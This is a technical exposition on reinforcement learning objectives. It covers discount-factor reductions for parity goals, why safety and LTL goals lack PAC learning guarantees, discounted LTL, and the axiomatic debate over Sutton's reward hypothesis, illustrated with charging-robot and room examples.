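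The reduction works because neither player needs memory in either game. According to *The complexity of mean payoff games using universal graphs* (2018), a memoryless strategy for Eve guarantees an average of at least 0 if and only if the moves it allows contain no cycle with a negative sum. A cycle that repeats no position has at most n steps. If its smallest priority is p, a position with that priority contributes a weight of absolute value nᵈ⁻ᵖ, while the other positions can contribute at most (n − 1)nᵈ⁻ᵖ⁻¹ with the opposite sign, which is less. The sum is therefore positive if p is even and negative if p is odd.

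Zwick and Paterson's 1996 reduction then replaces the average with a discounted sum. As *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (2011) describes, it adds a discount factor and leaves the graph and rewards unchanged. If the rewards are integers with absolute value at most W, Allamigeon and colleagues report that Zwick and Paterson's threshold for 1/(1 − γ) is at most 8Wn³. The parity rewards have W = nᵈ, so 8nᵈ⁺³ is enough. For recurrence on ten positions, that is 80,000, or γ = 0.9999875. The newer bound of Allamigeon and colleagues lowers this to about 6,600, or γ = 0.99985. With priorities up to 5 on the same ten positions, the older formula gives 800 million.

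For a single agent, this means that a designer can express "b infinitely often" without knowing where any action leads, if they know that the environment is deterministic and has at most n states. A reward of n for each b and −1 for every other step, with γ above 1 − 1/(8n⁴), gives the right optimal policies. The impossibility results don't rule this out. The earlier argument against discounted reward in deterministic environments used corridors of unlimited length, but here n limits their length. The four-state proof kept the number of states fixed but varied the probabilities. Without chance, there are only finitely many ways to connect n states, so a single discount factor can work for all of them.

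### Rewards that count visits

The first step of this reduction fails when outcomes are random, and no discount factor can fix it. The two-wing building with a 0.1 risk of a fall in the near wing has 13 states, so the recurrence reward is 13 per step on a dock and −1 otherwise. The near wing then averages 11.6 per step and the safe far wing 0.4, so this reward wrongly ranks the near wing higher, as does a reward of 1 per step on a dock.

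As γ tends to 1, the discounted values end up in this order too, so the discounted-optimal policy is guaranteed to be wrong when γ is above the Blackwell threshold. A smaller γ can even happen to give a better policy, as in the example from Voloshin and colleagues.

### Raising the factor in stages

If maximizing the limit-average reward achieves the goal, a learner doesn't need to know in advance how close to 1 γ must be, because it can keep raising γ toward 1. In stage k, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves the discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, to within an error of 1/k and with a failure probability of at most 1/k². The expected number of failed stages is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

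If a deterministic memoryless policy's average reward is δ below the best, its discounted value in stage k is roughly δk below the best. This gap grows with k while the permitted error shrinks, so the algorithm eventually excludes every such policy. The paper proves that, with probability 1, there is a stage from which every policy the algorithm returns is average-optimal.

With the waiting state and q = 0.001, the discount factor passes the threshold just after stage 9,001. With q = 0.0001, it passes just after stage 90,001. A learner that doesn't know q can't tell which of these stages it has to wait for.

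## What each criterion costs when the environment must be learned

A learner estimates transition probabilities from finitely many trials, so its model of the environment is usually slightly wrong. These small errors matter least under discounted reward because it gives so little weight to late steps, which is also why it can express so few goals.

### Small errors in the model

Alur and colleagues call two MDPs δ-close if they have the same states, actions, starting state and labels, and no transition probability differs by more than δ. A criterion is robust if a good enough model always leads to a good policy. More exactly, for every MDP and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any policy optimal in a δ-close MDP has a value within ε of the optimum in the original.

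The simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) shows that discounted reward is robust. Suppose the same policy runs in both MDPs, with chance producing the same outcome in both whenever possible. If an action has at most two possible next states, the two runs separate with probability at most δ at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1, runs that separate at step t differ in value by at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Summing δγᵗ/(1 − γ) over all t bounds the difference between the policy's values in the two MDPs by δ/(1 − γ)². A policy that is optimal for the wrong model therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² in the true environment.

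With γ = 0.99, values go up to 100, and an error of δ = 0.00005 reduces the value by at most 1% of that maximum. With γ = 0.999, the same guarantee requires δ = 0.000005. The allowed error shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1, and with limit-average reward no positive δ gives this guarantee.

### How an error of any size can reverse the best choice

Suppose a robot must never fall, and it is in a room where it is safe if it stays but falls down a shaft if it leaves. Now suppose the robot's model is wrong by δ, so that it gives staying a probability δ of causing a fall at each step, and leaving a probability δ of leading to a safe ledge. According to this model, a robot that stays forever is certain to fall eventually, so the best policy is to leave at once, which reaches the ledge with probability δ. In the true environment, this policy always leads to a fall, while staying never does.

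This happens for every δ > 0. Alur and colleagues adapt an environment of this kind from Littman and colleagues to prove that safety is not robust. Limit-average reward isn't robust either, because a reward of 1 per step until the first fall has an average equal to the probability of staying safe.

Under discounted reward, staying is the better choice in both models. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.0001 and a reward of −1 for the first fall, staying is worth about −0.01 in the wrong model and leaving about −0.99. In that model, staying leads to a fall after 10,000 steps on average, which is so late that the fall hardly affects the discounted value.

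This example doesn't yet show that safety is hard to learn. A learner that relies on observed frequencies would never see a fall while staying, so it would correctly estimate the risk as 0. If the risk were really δ and the learner missed it, staying would reduce its probability of success by only δ, because leaving succeeds with probability at most δ.

### Two rooms that a learner cannot tell apart

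A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if the number of mistakes it makes has a limit that holds in every environment of a given size. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability p. With probability at least 1 − p, the algorithm outputs at most N policies that are more than ε below the optimum. N may depend on ε, p, the numbers of states and actions, and the size of the goal's description, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

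Discounted reward has PAC algorithms, but Alur and colleagues prove that safety has none. Their proof uses two environments in which a robot starts in one room and can stay there or go through a one-way door into a second. One room's floor is sound, while the other's collapses with probability δ at each step. The environments differ only in which floor is sound. The robot should never use the door if the first room is sound, and should go through at once if the second is.

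For ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the optimum in both environments. If the first room's floor is sound, a policy within ε of the optimum must stay in that room forever with probability at least 1 − ε. If that floor is weak, all those runs end in a fall, so the same policy succeeds with probability at most ε, which is more than ε below the optimum.

Suppose that, for such an ε, a PAC algorithm outputs at most a million bad policies with probability at least 0.9. The proof considers its first 2,000,001 policies and a small enough δ, such as 5 × 10⁻⁸:

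1. Whichever floor is weak, the probability that it survives all 2,000,001 steps is about 0.905.
2. With probability at least 0.8, the floor survives and the algorithm also keeps its promise of at most a million bad policies.
3. As long as no floor collapses, the algorithm observes exactly what it would observe if both floors were sound. If it runs with two sound floors, then with probability at least 0.8 at most a million of its policies are bad for a weak first floor. The same is true for a weak second floor.
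4. These two events can't happen together, because each of the 2,000,001 policies is bad for at least one of the environments. But two events that exclude each other can't both have probability 0.8.

The same argument works for any other N, with a smaller δ. Alur and colleagues note that a modified version applies to reachability. Limit-average reward has no PAC algorithm either, since it can encode safety exactly.

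A discounted learner can't tell the rooms apart any better, but it doesn't need to, because with γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 for a fall, choosing the weak room lowers its discounted return by only about 0.000005.

### Why altering the environment does not help

Random termination alters the environment so that a reward fits the goal better. If an alteration made discounted reward fit the goal, we could try using a PAC algorithm for discounted reward. Such an algorithm guarantees only a nearly optimal policy, so the alteration must also be robust: for every ε > 0, there must be an ε′ > 0 such that any policy whose reward is within ε′ of the best achieves the goal with probability within ε of the best.

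Alur and colleagues prove that no such alteration exists for safety if the learner must be able to simulate each altered step with at most one real step, without knowing the transition probabilities. The proof uses the room with the shaft and its δ-close copy. Because the designer doesn't know the probabilities, both environments get the same alteration and reward, so the altered environments also differ by at most δ.

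Discounted reward is robust, so if δ is small enough, a policy that is optimal in the altered copy is within ε′ of the optimum in the altered original. The policy should therefore keep the robot safe in the original with probability at least 1 − ε. But it is also optimal for safety in the copy, so it leaves the room at once, which is certain to fail in the original.

The proof extends to any fixed number of real steps per altered step. Alur and colleagues leave open whether an unlimited number would help, but point out that simulating a single step could then take arbitrarily long.

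The translation to limit-average reward in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* meets the robustness requirement, with ε′ = ε. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because limit-average reward isn't robust. The translation gives the learner a standard problem, but that problem is just as sensitive to small errors as the original goal.

### Which goals can have a PAC guarantee

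Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal has a PAC algorithm if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the goal is met. Goals with such a deadline, like "c holds now and at the next step", are also the only ones for which a discounted reward can separate success from failure by a clear margin.

The example for reachability is an agent in a state g whose goal is to reach a target h. One action leads to h with probability q, the other leads to a dead end with probability q, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The agent doesn't know which action is which. In N attempts, it sees a transition out of g with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 10⁻⁸ and a million attempts, this is about 1%, so the agent will almost certainly have to guess which action leads to h. The impossibility result holds even if the learner has a simulator that can sample any action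 in any state.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* proves that continuity is a more general condition for a PAC guarantee. Let H be the horizon after which the value of a trace can change by at most ε. The learner can treat each history of up to H steps as a state and give a single reward at step H, based on some fixed continuation of the history. An existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length can then solve the problem.

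This proves a bound exists, but the bound can be enormous. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1% of the maximum value, H is 459. An environment with two states and two actions then has about 10²⁷⁶ histories. By design, the paper's definition of PAC doesn't require efficiency.

If a program can approximate the value to any accuracy, the learner can compute H by trying longer and longer horizons until the program never needs to read beyond the horizon. The paper uses this to show that discounted reward machines are PAC-learnable, as is the reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with any two fixed discount factors. A learner can therefore get a guarantee for the substitute reward but not for the LTL goal, because the discount factors that make the reward agree with the goal depend on unknown probabilities.

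According to the paper, the same proof strategy covers the ζ construction of Hahn and colleagues, but it does so only if the learner also discounts the steps between accepting states. Without that discount, a trace that reaches h at step k can have value 1 for every k, and a trace that never reaches h has value 0, so learning this value is as hard as learning reachability.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an objective to be PAC-learnable. Suppose every trace has value 1 except the trace a, b, a, a, b, a, a, a, b and so on, which has value 0. This objective isn't continuous, but learning it is trivial because every memoryless policy in a finite MDP produces the exceptional trace with probability 0. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature, and conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, existing PAC-learnable objectives.

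### Convergence without a deadline

A learner can still find an optimal policy eventually by using the staged algorithm from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. In stage k, the algorithm uses γ = 1 − 1/k and permits an error of 1/k. Combined with the reward machine that records transitions, it converges for every omega-regular objective, which answers another question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

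In the two rooms, suppose the robot earns 1 per step until it falls. With δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the weak room's discounted value is more than 1/k below the sound room's from about stage 273 onward. By the simulation bound, stage k requires estimating the probabilities only to within 1/(2k³), which is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at stage 273. In later stages, the robot can detect still smaller risks. But if neither floor has collapsed, it can't tell whether both are sound or one is slightly weak, so it never knows when it can stop learning.

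The convergence proof works only if each stage returns a deterministic policy, although the paper states the result for all memoryless policies. A randomized policy could leave the sound room with a tiny probability at each step. If this probability shrank fast enough from stage to stage, each stage's policy would pass the test for discounted reward, yet it would be certain to end up in the weak room and fall.

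### What extra knowledge buys

PAC guarantees become possible if the learner knows more about the environment, such as a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. If the bound is 0.001, a floor that can collapse has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving 6,905 steps, so a robot that has tested a floor for that long can be fairly confident that the floor is sound. Alur and colleagues cite several statistical model checking algorithms that use such a bound.

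Knowing which transitions are possible would also settle the choice between the two rooms, but it isn't always enough. Suppose one action leads to the target with probability 2q and to a dead end with probability q, while the other leads to the target with probability q and to a dead end with probability 2q. Both actions have the same possible transitions, but repeating the first succeeds with probability 2/3 and repeating the second with probability 1/3. If q is tiny, the learner again needs a very long time to find out which action is better.

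Some algorithms therefore require information about time. Fu and Topcu's (2014) algorithm uses a mixing time, which is how long a policy must run before its average return is close to the long-run value. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi's (2024) algorithm needs a recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy settles into satisfying the goal. A learner that doesn't know the required time can try larger and larger guesses, but then its mistakes have no bound known in advance.

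Another option is to report the remaining uncertainty. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that gives a confidence interval for the probability of success, but in the worst case this interval is uninformative. Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that reducing the number of samples, as Shao aims to do, cannot give a PAC guarantee for all LTL goals in unrestricted environments.

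### Discounting the logic itself

A designer can also change the goal. Cutting off every trace after a fixed number of steps makes learning possible, but "c again and again" and "eventually always c" then both mean that c holds at the last step. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, instead study a logic that keeps the two goals distinct. It has the same formulas as LTL, but a formula's value on a trace is a number between 0 and 1. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "or" takes the larger of two values, and the temporal operators discount by a factor λ below 1.

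| Formula | Value of a trace |
|---|---|
| F c | λⁿ if c first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does |
| G c | 1 − λⁿ if c first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does |
| FG c | the largest λⁿ(1 − λᵐ) over all blocks of m steps with c that start at step n |
| GF c | 1 minus the largest such value over all blocks without c |

This logic reflects the structure of a goal better than a reward for each good step does. Suppose c holds at every second step, starting with the first. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.01 for each step where c holds, the discounted reward totals about 0.50, although c never holds permanently. With λ = 0.99, the discounted value of FG c is only 0.01, because c never holds for more than one step in a row.

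The logic also has a PAC algorithm. For an error of ε, the learner only needs to consider about log ε / log λ steps, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. It can then store the labels seen so far and solve a task of fixed length.

But the discounted formulas no longer express the original goals. With λ = 0.99, FG c still has a higher value on 69 good steps followed by bad ones forever than on 69 bad steps followed by good ones forever, as under discounted reward. For GF c, a robot that charges at every tenth step forever gets about 0.91, but one that charges for 300 steps and then never again gets 0.95.

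A contradiction can have a positive value. No trace satisfies both "always c" and "eventually not c", but with λ = 0.99 an agent gets almost 0.5 for the combination by keeping c true for 69 steps and then making it false.

The paper shows how to build an abstract reward machine whose discounted reward equals the formula's value on every trace, provided all operators use the same λ. For G c, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step until c first fails. It follows that an optimal policy needs only finite memory, and that discounted reward machines can express everything these formulas can.

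With different discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. In the paper's example, the agent waits for a random time, then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third, balancing two values that shrink at different rates. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 127 steps after a wait of 10 steps, and about 475 steps after a wait of 50, so the agent must remember exactly how long it waited. A PAC algorithm can still learn a nearly optimal policy in this case, but the paper leaves open how to compute an optimal one, even when the transition probabilities are known.

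## What the results show about the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. He proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward.

The wording of the reward hypothesis leaves several choices open. Over an infinite run, the "cumulative sum" could be discounted or undiscounted, and many researchers also accept the long-run average. The reward could depend on the latest transition, a finite memory or the whole history. A designer might write a new reward for each environment or want one that works in all of them. The reward might only have to identify the best policies, or it might have to rank every policy correctly.

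### Ranking every policy

Subramani and colleagues tested the ranking version on 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they asked whether, in every finite environment, the first formalism can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the second can. The designer may choose a different reward or formula for each environment.

Subramani and colleagues show that discounted reward, limit-average reward (both Markovian) and LTL, which ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula, are mutually incomparable. For each one, there is a policy ranking that it cannot express but the other two can. Simple environments in which a robot starts in a hall illustrate why.

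Suppose that at each step the robot moves with probability p from the hall to a room that it never leaves. In the desired ranking, all policies with p above 0 tie for first and p = 0 comes last. LTL expresses this ranking with "eventually in the room", and limit-average reward expresses it with a reward of 1 per step in the room. Discounted reward can't express it, for the same reason as with the patrol robot. Its value is continuous in p, so if all policies with p above 0 tie, p = 0 must tie with them. A reward machine doesn't help, because its discounted value is also continuous in p.

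Suppose the hall has three doors to three rooms, and the designer wants to rank the rooms first, second and third. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 per step produce this ranking under discounting and under averaging. But a trace either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, so each door has a success probability of 0 or 1, and at least two doors tie.

Finally, suppose a red door and a blue door lead to the same room, and the designer wants the robot to use the red one. A single discounted reward for using the red door expresses this, and so does a formula about the first move. The limit average does not depend on the first move, so all policies score the same.

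The last failure depends on the reward being Markovian. A reward machine that remembers the door could give 1 per step forever after the red door. The 17 formalisms include reward machines only with discounting, but combining them with limit-average reward can achieve more than either does alone. In the patrol robot's two-state building, discounted reward could not rank memoryless policies by their probability of charging forever. A reward machine with limit-average reward can do this. It gives 1 per step until the robot first leaves the dock, 0 per step during that first trip, and 1 per step from the first return onwards. The average is 0 if the robot leaves and never returns, and 1 for every other memoryless policy. This works because a memoryless robot that can return once will always return.

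### Goals as preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask which preferences a reward can represent. They take a goal to be a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The relation is defined without reference to the environment. One policy is at least as good as another if there is a number N such that, for every n ≥ N, the designer likes the first policy's distribution over n-step histories at least as much as the second's. The designer's preference between the two may switch back and forth for n < N.

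Each transition t has a reward r(t) and its own discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their expected discounted sums of reward over the first n steps, and again the better policy is the one that eventually stays ahead. If every γ(t) is 1, this covers limit-average reward, because a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher sum and keeps it. If the averages are equal, a policy is still better if its sum eventually stays higher, so a single reward for the red door would be enough to decide between two such policies.

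The preferences must first satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which are the standard conditions for rational choice under risk:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the designer prefers.
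- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences over distributions satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank distributions by the expected value of some utility u, which assigns a number to each history. If the reward may depend on the whole history, these axioms are enough for a reward to express the preferences, because the reward for a step can be the utility after the step minus the utility before it. If the empty history has utility 0, the first n rewards add up to the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues note that such a reward may need memory of the whole history, which a bounded agent doesn't have.

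### Recurrence with an unlimited clock

The goal GF c, "charge infinitely often", requires much less than complete memory. Let the utility of an n-step history be 1 if the robot has charged at least once in the last √n steps (rounded up), and 0 otherwise. The robot receives +1 when it charges after too long a gap and −1 when a gap becomes too long. Computing this reward takes two counters, one for the steps so far and one for the steps since the last charge.

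On a circuit that passes a dock every ten steps, the window always contains a charge from step 100 onwards, so the sum of rewards stays at 1. If the circuit passes a dock every 1,000 steps, the same is true from step 1,000,000. If the robot stops charging, the window eventually contains no charges and the sum stays at 0.

The same reward works in every finite environment. Under a finite-memory policy, a run eventually settles into a set of states where charging either keeps recurring or never happens again. If it recurs, the chance of a gap longer than k steps shrinks exponentially with k, so the chance of an empty window tends to 0, and the expected sum tends to the probability of charging infinitely often. For a policy with unlimited memory, the expected sum can't exceed the probability of success in the limit, because the sum never exceeds 1 and is eventually 0 on every failing run. Some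 memoryless policy is always optimal for GF c in a finite environment, so every policy that is optimal for this reward is also optimal for the goal.

This rule uses only labels and a clock, with no discounting and no knowledge of the transitions. The impossibility results for total and limit-average reward don't rule it out, because they concern machines with finitely many states. The reward's memory can therefore matter as much as the criterion. But an unbounded clock gives the machine infinitely many states, so the ordinary algorithms for finite MDPs no longer apply.

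The corresponding reward for persistence, with utility 1 if c held throughout the last √n steps, is less successful. Its expected sum tends to the probability of FG c under every finite-memory policy, but not under every policy. Suppose a robot leaves the dock for one step at step n with probability about 1/n. With probability 1 it leaves infinitely often and so violates FG c, but the chance that it left in the last √n steps tends to 0, so its expected sum tends to 1.

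### Why finite histories cannot rank all policies

The clock also fails to rank all policies for GF c. A robot that charges only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on achieves the goal, but the gaps between charges soon exceed the window, so its reward sum keeps falling back to 0.

Every other utility on finite histories also misranks some policies, even in the two-state building. Suppose some u ranked all policies correctly by their probability of charging forever. Let g be the trace in which the robot never leaves the dock, and b the trace in which it leaves at once and never returns. Since g must be strictly better, its first n steps have a higher utility than those of b for infinitely many n. Call these n the test lengths, and consider the midpoint between the two utilities at each one.

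1. A robot that is certain to charge forever must rank above one that follows g with probability 3/4 and b otherwise. Its utility is therefore above the midpoint at all but finitely many test lengths.
2. A robot that is certain to stop charging must rank below one that follows g with probability 1/4 and b otherwise. Its utility is therefore below the midpoint at all but finitely many test lengths.
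3. Now let the robot stay in the corridor until its utility is below the midpoint at a test length. By step 2, this must happen. The robot then charges once, returns to the corridor and does the same again, without end.

This robot charges infinitely often, but its utility is below the midpoint at infinitely many test lengths, which contradicts step 1.

Here u may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the obstacle is the restriction to finite histories and eventual preference. Bowling and colleagues describe eventual preference as only one simple way to handle infinite sequences.

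### The fifth axiom

For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding a transition t in front of two distributions A and B multiply the difference between them by γ(t). In terms of utility,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)),

where t·A means "first t, then A". The axiom itself doesn't mention utility. It requires indifference between two mixtures, one of t·A and B, the other of t·B and A, with weights 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)).

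Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markovian reward r and a discount function γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every finite history h, with utility 0 for the empty history. To derive the recursion, let A be h and B the empty history. The axiom then gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and r(t) is simply u(t).

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had used separate axioms for a similar purpose. One of these, additivity, is equivalent to the new axiom with γ(t) = 1 for all t, given the other four axioms.

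The fifth axiom excludes goals that need memory. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the designer wants different colours in the two rooms. The buttons don't affect where the robot goes, so under a Markovian reward each button adds a fixed amount to the value. Red–blue and blue–red together are worth as much as red–red and blue–blue together, so the two good policies can't both be better than the two bad ones. One bit of memory solves the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains a counterexample of this type, and Bowling and colleagues trace it to a violation of the fifth axiom.

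### Testing recurrence on infinite traces

Recurrence satisfies this axiom and all the others if we apply them to infinite traces. Let a trace w have utility u(w) = 1 if c holds infinitely often and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is then the probability that c recurs. The first four axioms hold because the preferences are based on expected utility. Adding one step t at the start doesn't change whether c recurs, so u(t·w) = u(w), and the fifth axiom holds with γ(t) = 1.

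But the recursion u(t·w) = r(t) + γ(t)u(w) now makes the reward 0 on every transition. If a trace w fails, u(t·w) and u(w) are both 0, so r(t) = 0. If it succeeds, both are 1, so 1 = r(t) + γ(t) and therefore γ(t) = 1. Every sum of rewards is then 0, and all policies tie.

On a finite history, applying the recursion repeatedly eventually reaches the empty history, which is worth 0, so the utility equals the sum of the rewards. An infinite trace never reaches the empty history. After k steps, its utility is the sum of the first k discounted rewards plus a remainder, which is the utility of the rest of the trace multiplied by all the discount factors so far. For recurrence, this remainder equals the entire utility, however large k is.

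For reachability and safety, the remainder disappears:

| Goal | Utility if met / not met | Reward r(t) | γ(t) | Remainder in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 1 / 0 | 1 on reaching the target, otherwise 0 | 0 on reaching the target, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 / −1 | −1 at the violation, otherwise 0 | 0 at the violation, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| Recurrence | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 if met, 0 if not |

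For safety, it matters which traces have utility 0. If a safe trace had utility 1 and an unsafe trace had utility 0, every reward would again be 0, and a safe trace would have a remainder of 1 forever. Subtracting 1 from both utilities solves this. No such shift works for recurrence, because the remainders of successful and failing traces always differ by 1. The same is true of persistence and any other goal that doesn't depend on how a trace begins.

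### When the distant future stops mattering

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already added a condition on the distant future, called horizon continuity. Suppose an agent follows a policy Π for n steps and then switches to another policy Ω. As n grows, the utility of this combination must approach the utility of following Π forever.

Recurrence violates horizon continuity. Let Π be staying on the dock and Ω leaving for good. Every combination of the two has utility 0, however late the robot leaves, but staying forever has utility 1. Pitis proves a recursion like the one above without using horizon continuity, so recurrence can satisfy the recursion and still have no useful reward. Discounted reward with bounded rewards always satisfies horizon continuity.

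However, horizon continuity is stronger than necessary for rewards to add up to the right utility. Safety also violates it, since a robot that stays safe for n steps and then causes an accident has utility −1 for every n, while one that stays safe forever has utility 0. The rewards for safety still add up correctly, because this only requires the expected remainder to tend to 0 under the policy the agent follows. For safety, the size of the expected remainder after k steps is the probability that the first violation is still to come, which tends to 0. For recurrence, it is the probability of success, which does not depend on k.

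The stronger condition helps in another way. Pitis proves that if an environment has an optimal memoryless policy, then for any γ below 1, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. The reward for an action is the best utility achievable after taking it, minus γ times the expected best utility from the next state. In the patrol robot's building, the best achievable probability of charging forever is always 1, whatever the robot has just done. Every action therefore gets a reward of 1 − γ, so patrolling the corridor forever is optimal, as is staying on the dock.

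Horizon continuity would rule this out. A policy that is optimal for Pitis's reward never takes an action that lowers the best achievable utility, so following it for any finite number of steps and then switching to a truly optimal policy loses nothing. By horizon continuity, following it forever loses nothing either. A robot in the corridor also loses nothing by postponing its return for any finite number of steps, and fails only if it postpones the return forever.

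Pitis's axioms don't imply a single discount factor. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low path (utility 100), a middle path (0) or a high path (50). It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. The assigned utilities satisfy all seven axioms, but Pitis shows that no fixed discount factor fits them all in an MDP with three states. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes would make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

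### Objections to the axioms

Much of the debate about the reward hypothesis concerns goals that violate an axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can violate independence and continuity, and that a risk-sensitive goal can violate the fifth axiom. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the point about constraints to biological drives that set minimum requirements. Recurrence satisfies every axiom, so it is a different kind of problem for the hypothesis.

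Weakening the axioms doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom. The reward then becomes a list of numbers, and a later number matters only if all earlier ones are equal. This suits a designer who puts safety before everything else. But the utility satisfies the same kind of recursion, and recurrence already satisfies continuity with a single number, so a longer list gives the agent no reason to charge again.

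Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the hypothesis a dogma, though they add that it doesn't really deserve the name and has been very productive. They want designers to recognize what the axioms exclude. Completeness, for instance, requires comparing even values such as happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable. They recommend being open to other ways of describing goals, including average reward and logic. The results on recurrence give another reason to do so, since a logical formula can express a coherent goal for which the recursion gives only zeros.

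Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences over policies to their meaning. Two different rewards can express the same preferences, and changing how rewards combine over time can change which preferences they express. Abel and Ho also rate average reward, Blackwell optimality and temporal logic as more expressive than Markovian reward. This is too simple for average reward if expressing a goal means ranking all policies, because in the red and blue doors example, discounted Markovian reward can express a ranking that limit-average Markovian reward cannot.

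*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and argues for eliminating reward functions. It says that maximizing reward makes agents hard to interpret, and that nobody knows how to split the value function of a problem as large as a Zelda game into a hierarchy of smaller value functions. This objection is about how useful rewards are for planning, so it would apply even if a reward could express every goal.

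### How much of the hypothesis survives

The hypothesis is best supported when the designer may fit the reward to the environment's states and actions, give it memory and use the long-run average. Le and colleagues' translation then covers every omega-regular objective, without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Although an average isn't a cumulative sum, a policy whose expected sum eventually stays at least as high as every other policy's also has the highest limit average. Maximizing the sum in Bowling and colleagues' sense therefore yields an optimal policy for the goal.

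Allowing the reward to depend on the environment can also make the hypothesis too easy to satisfy. A designer who knows the environment completely could compute an optimal policy and give a reward of −1 for every deviation from it. This would "express" any goal that has an optimal finite-memory policy, but the designer would have solved the problem before the agent started. Bowling and colleagues worry similarly that, if goals are defined by behaviour, the agent's intelligence might consist only of carrying out a given policy. Le and colleagues' result is much more substantial because their designer doesn't know which policy is best. Still, their reward machine contains a plan for every possible set of transitions, which is a lot to include in the description of a goal.

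The case against the hypothesis is strongest if the reward must follow from the goal alone. "Keep charging" means the same in every building, so a person can give this instruction without having seen the floor plan. Bowling and colleagues also treat goals as prior to the environment. This version of the hypothesis is false for finite machines that read only labels, because no such machine can express recurrence in every environment under any of the three criteria. Under discounting, none can express even reachability in every environment. The reward with the unlimited clock shows that the failure for recurrence depends on the limit on memory. Under discounting, no amount of memory helps as long as the rewards are bounded.

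A defender of the hypothesis can reply that infinite behaviour is an idealization. Every real robot stops working at some point, and Bowling and colleagues define preferences only over finite histories. If a robot lasts at most a million steps, any goal for its lifetime has been either met or missed by then, so a single reward at the end expresses the goal exactly.

The possibility of breaking down can justify discounting, because discounting is equivalent to ending the run at a random time. If a robot breaks down with probability 1% at each step, its probability of reaching a target before breaking down equals the discounted reward with γ = 0.99. Preferring a short, risky route to a long, sure one can then be correct, although it was wrong for a robot that could wait forever. But this justifies only the discount factor that matches the robot's actual breakdown rate.

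This reply works well for reachability and safety, which still make sense within a finite life. It works less well for recurrence. A robot that is certain to break down charges infinitely often with probability 0 under every policy, so all policies tie. The designer has to replace the goal with a finite one, such as "never go more than 1,000 steps without charging". A reward can express this goal exactly, at least in theory. In practice, the designer would need an undiscounted sum, because discounting with γ = 0.99 would shrink a reward at step 1,000,000 by a factor of about 10⁴³⁶⁵.

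The limit of 1,000 steps is also not part of the original goal. In a building where the only safe circuit passes a dock every 1,200 steps, no safe policy can meet this limit, even though the robot could keep returning to charge indefinitely. The designer must know roughly how far apart the docks are to choose a suitable limit.
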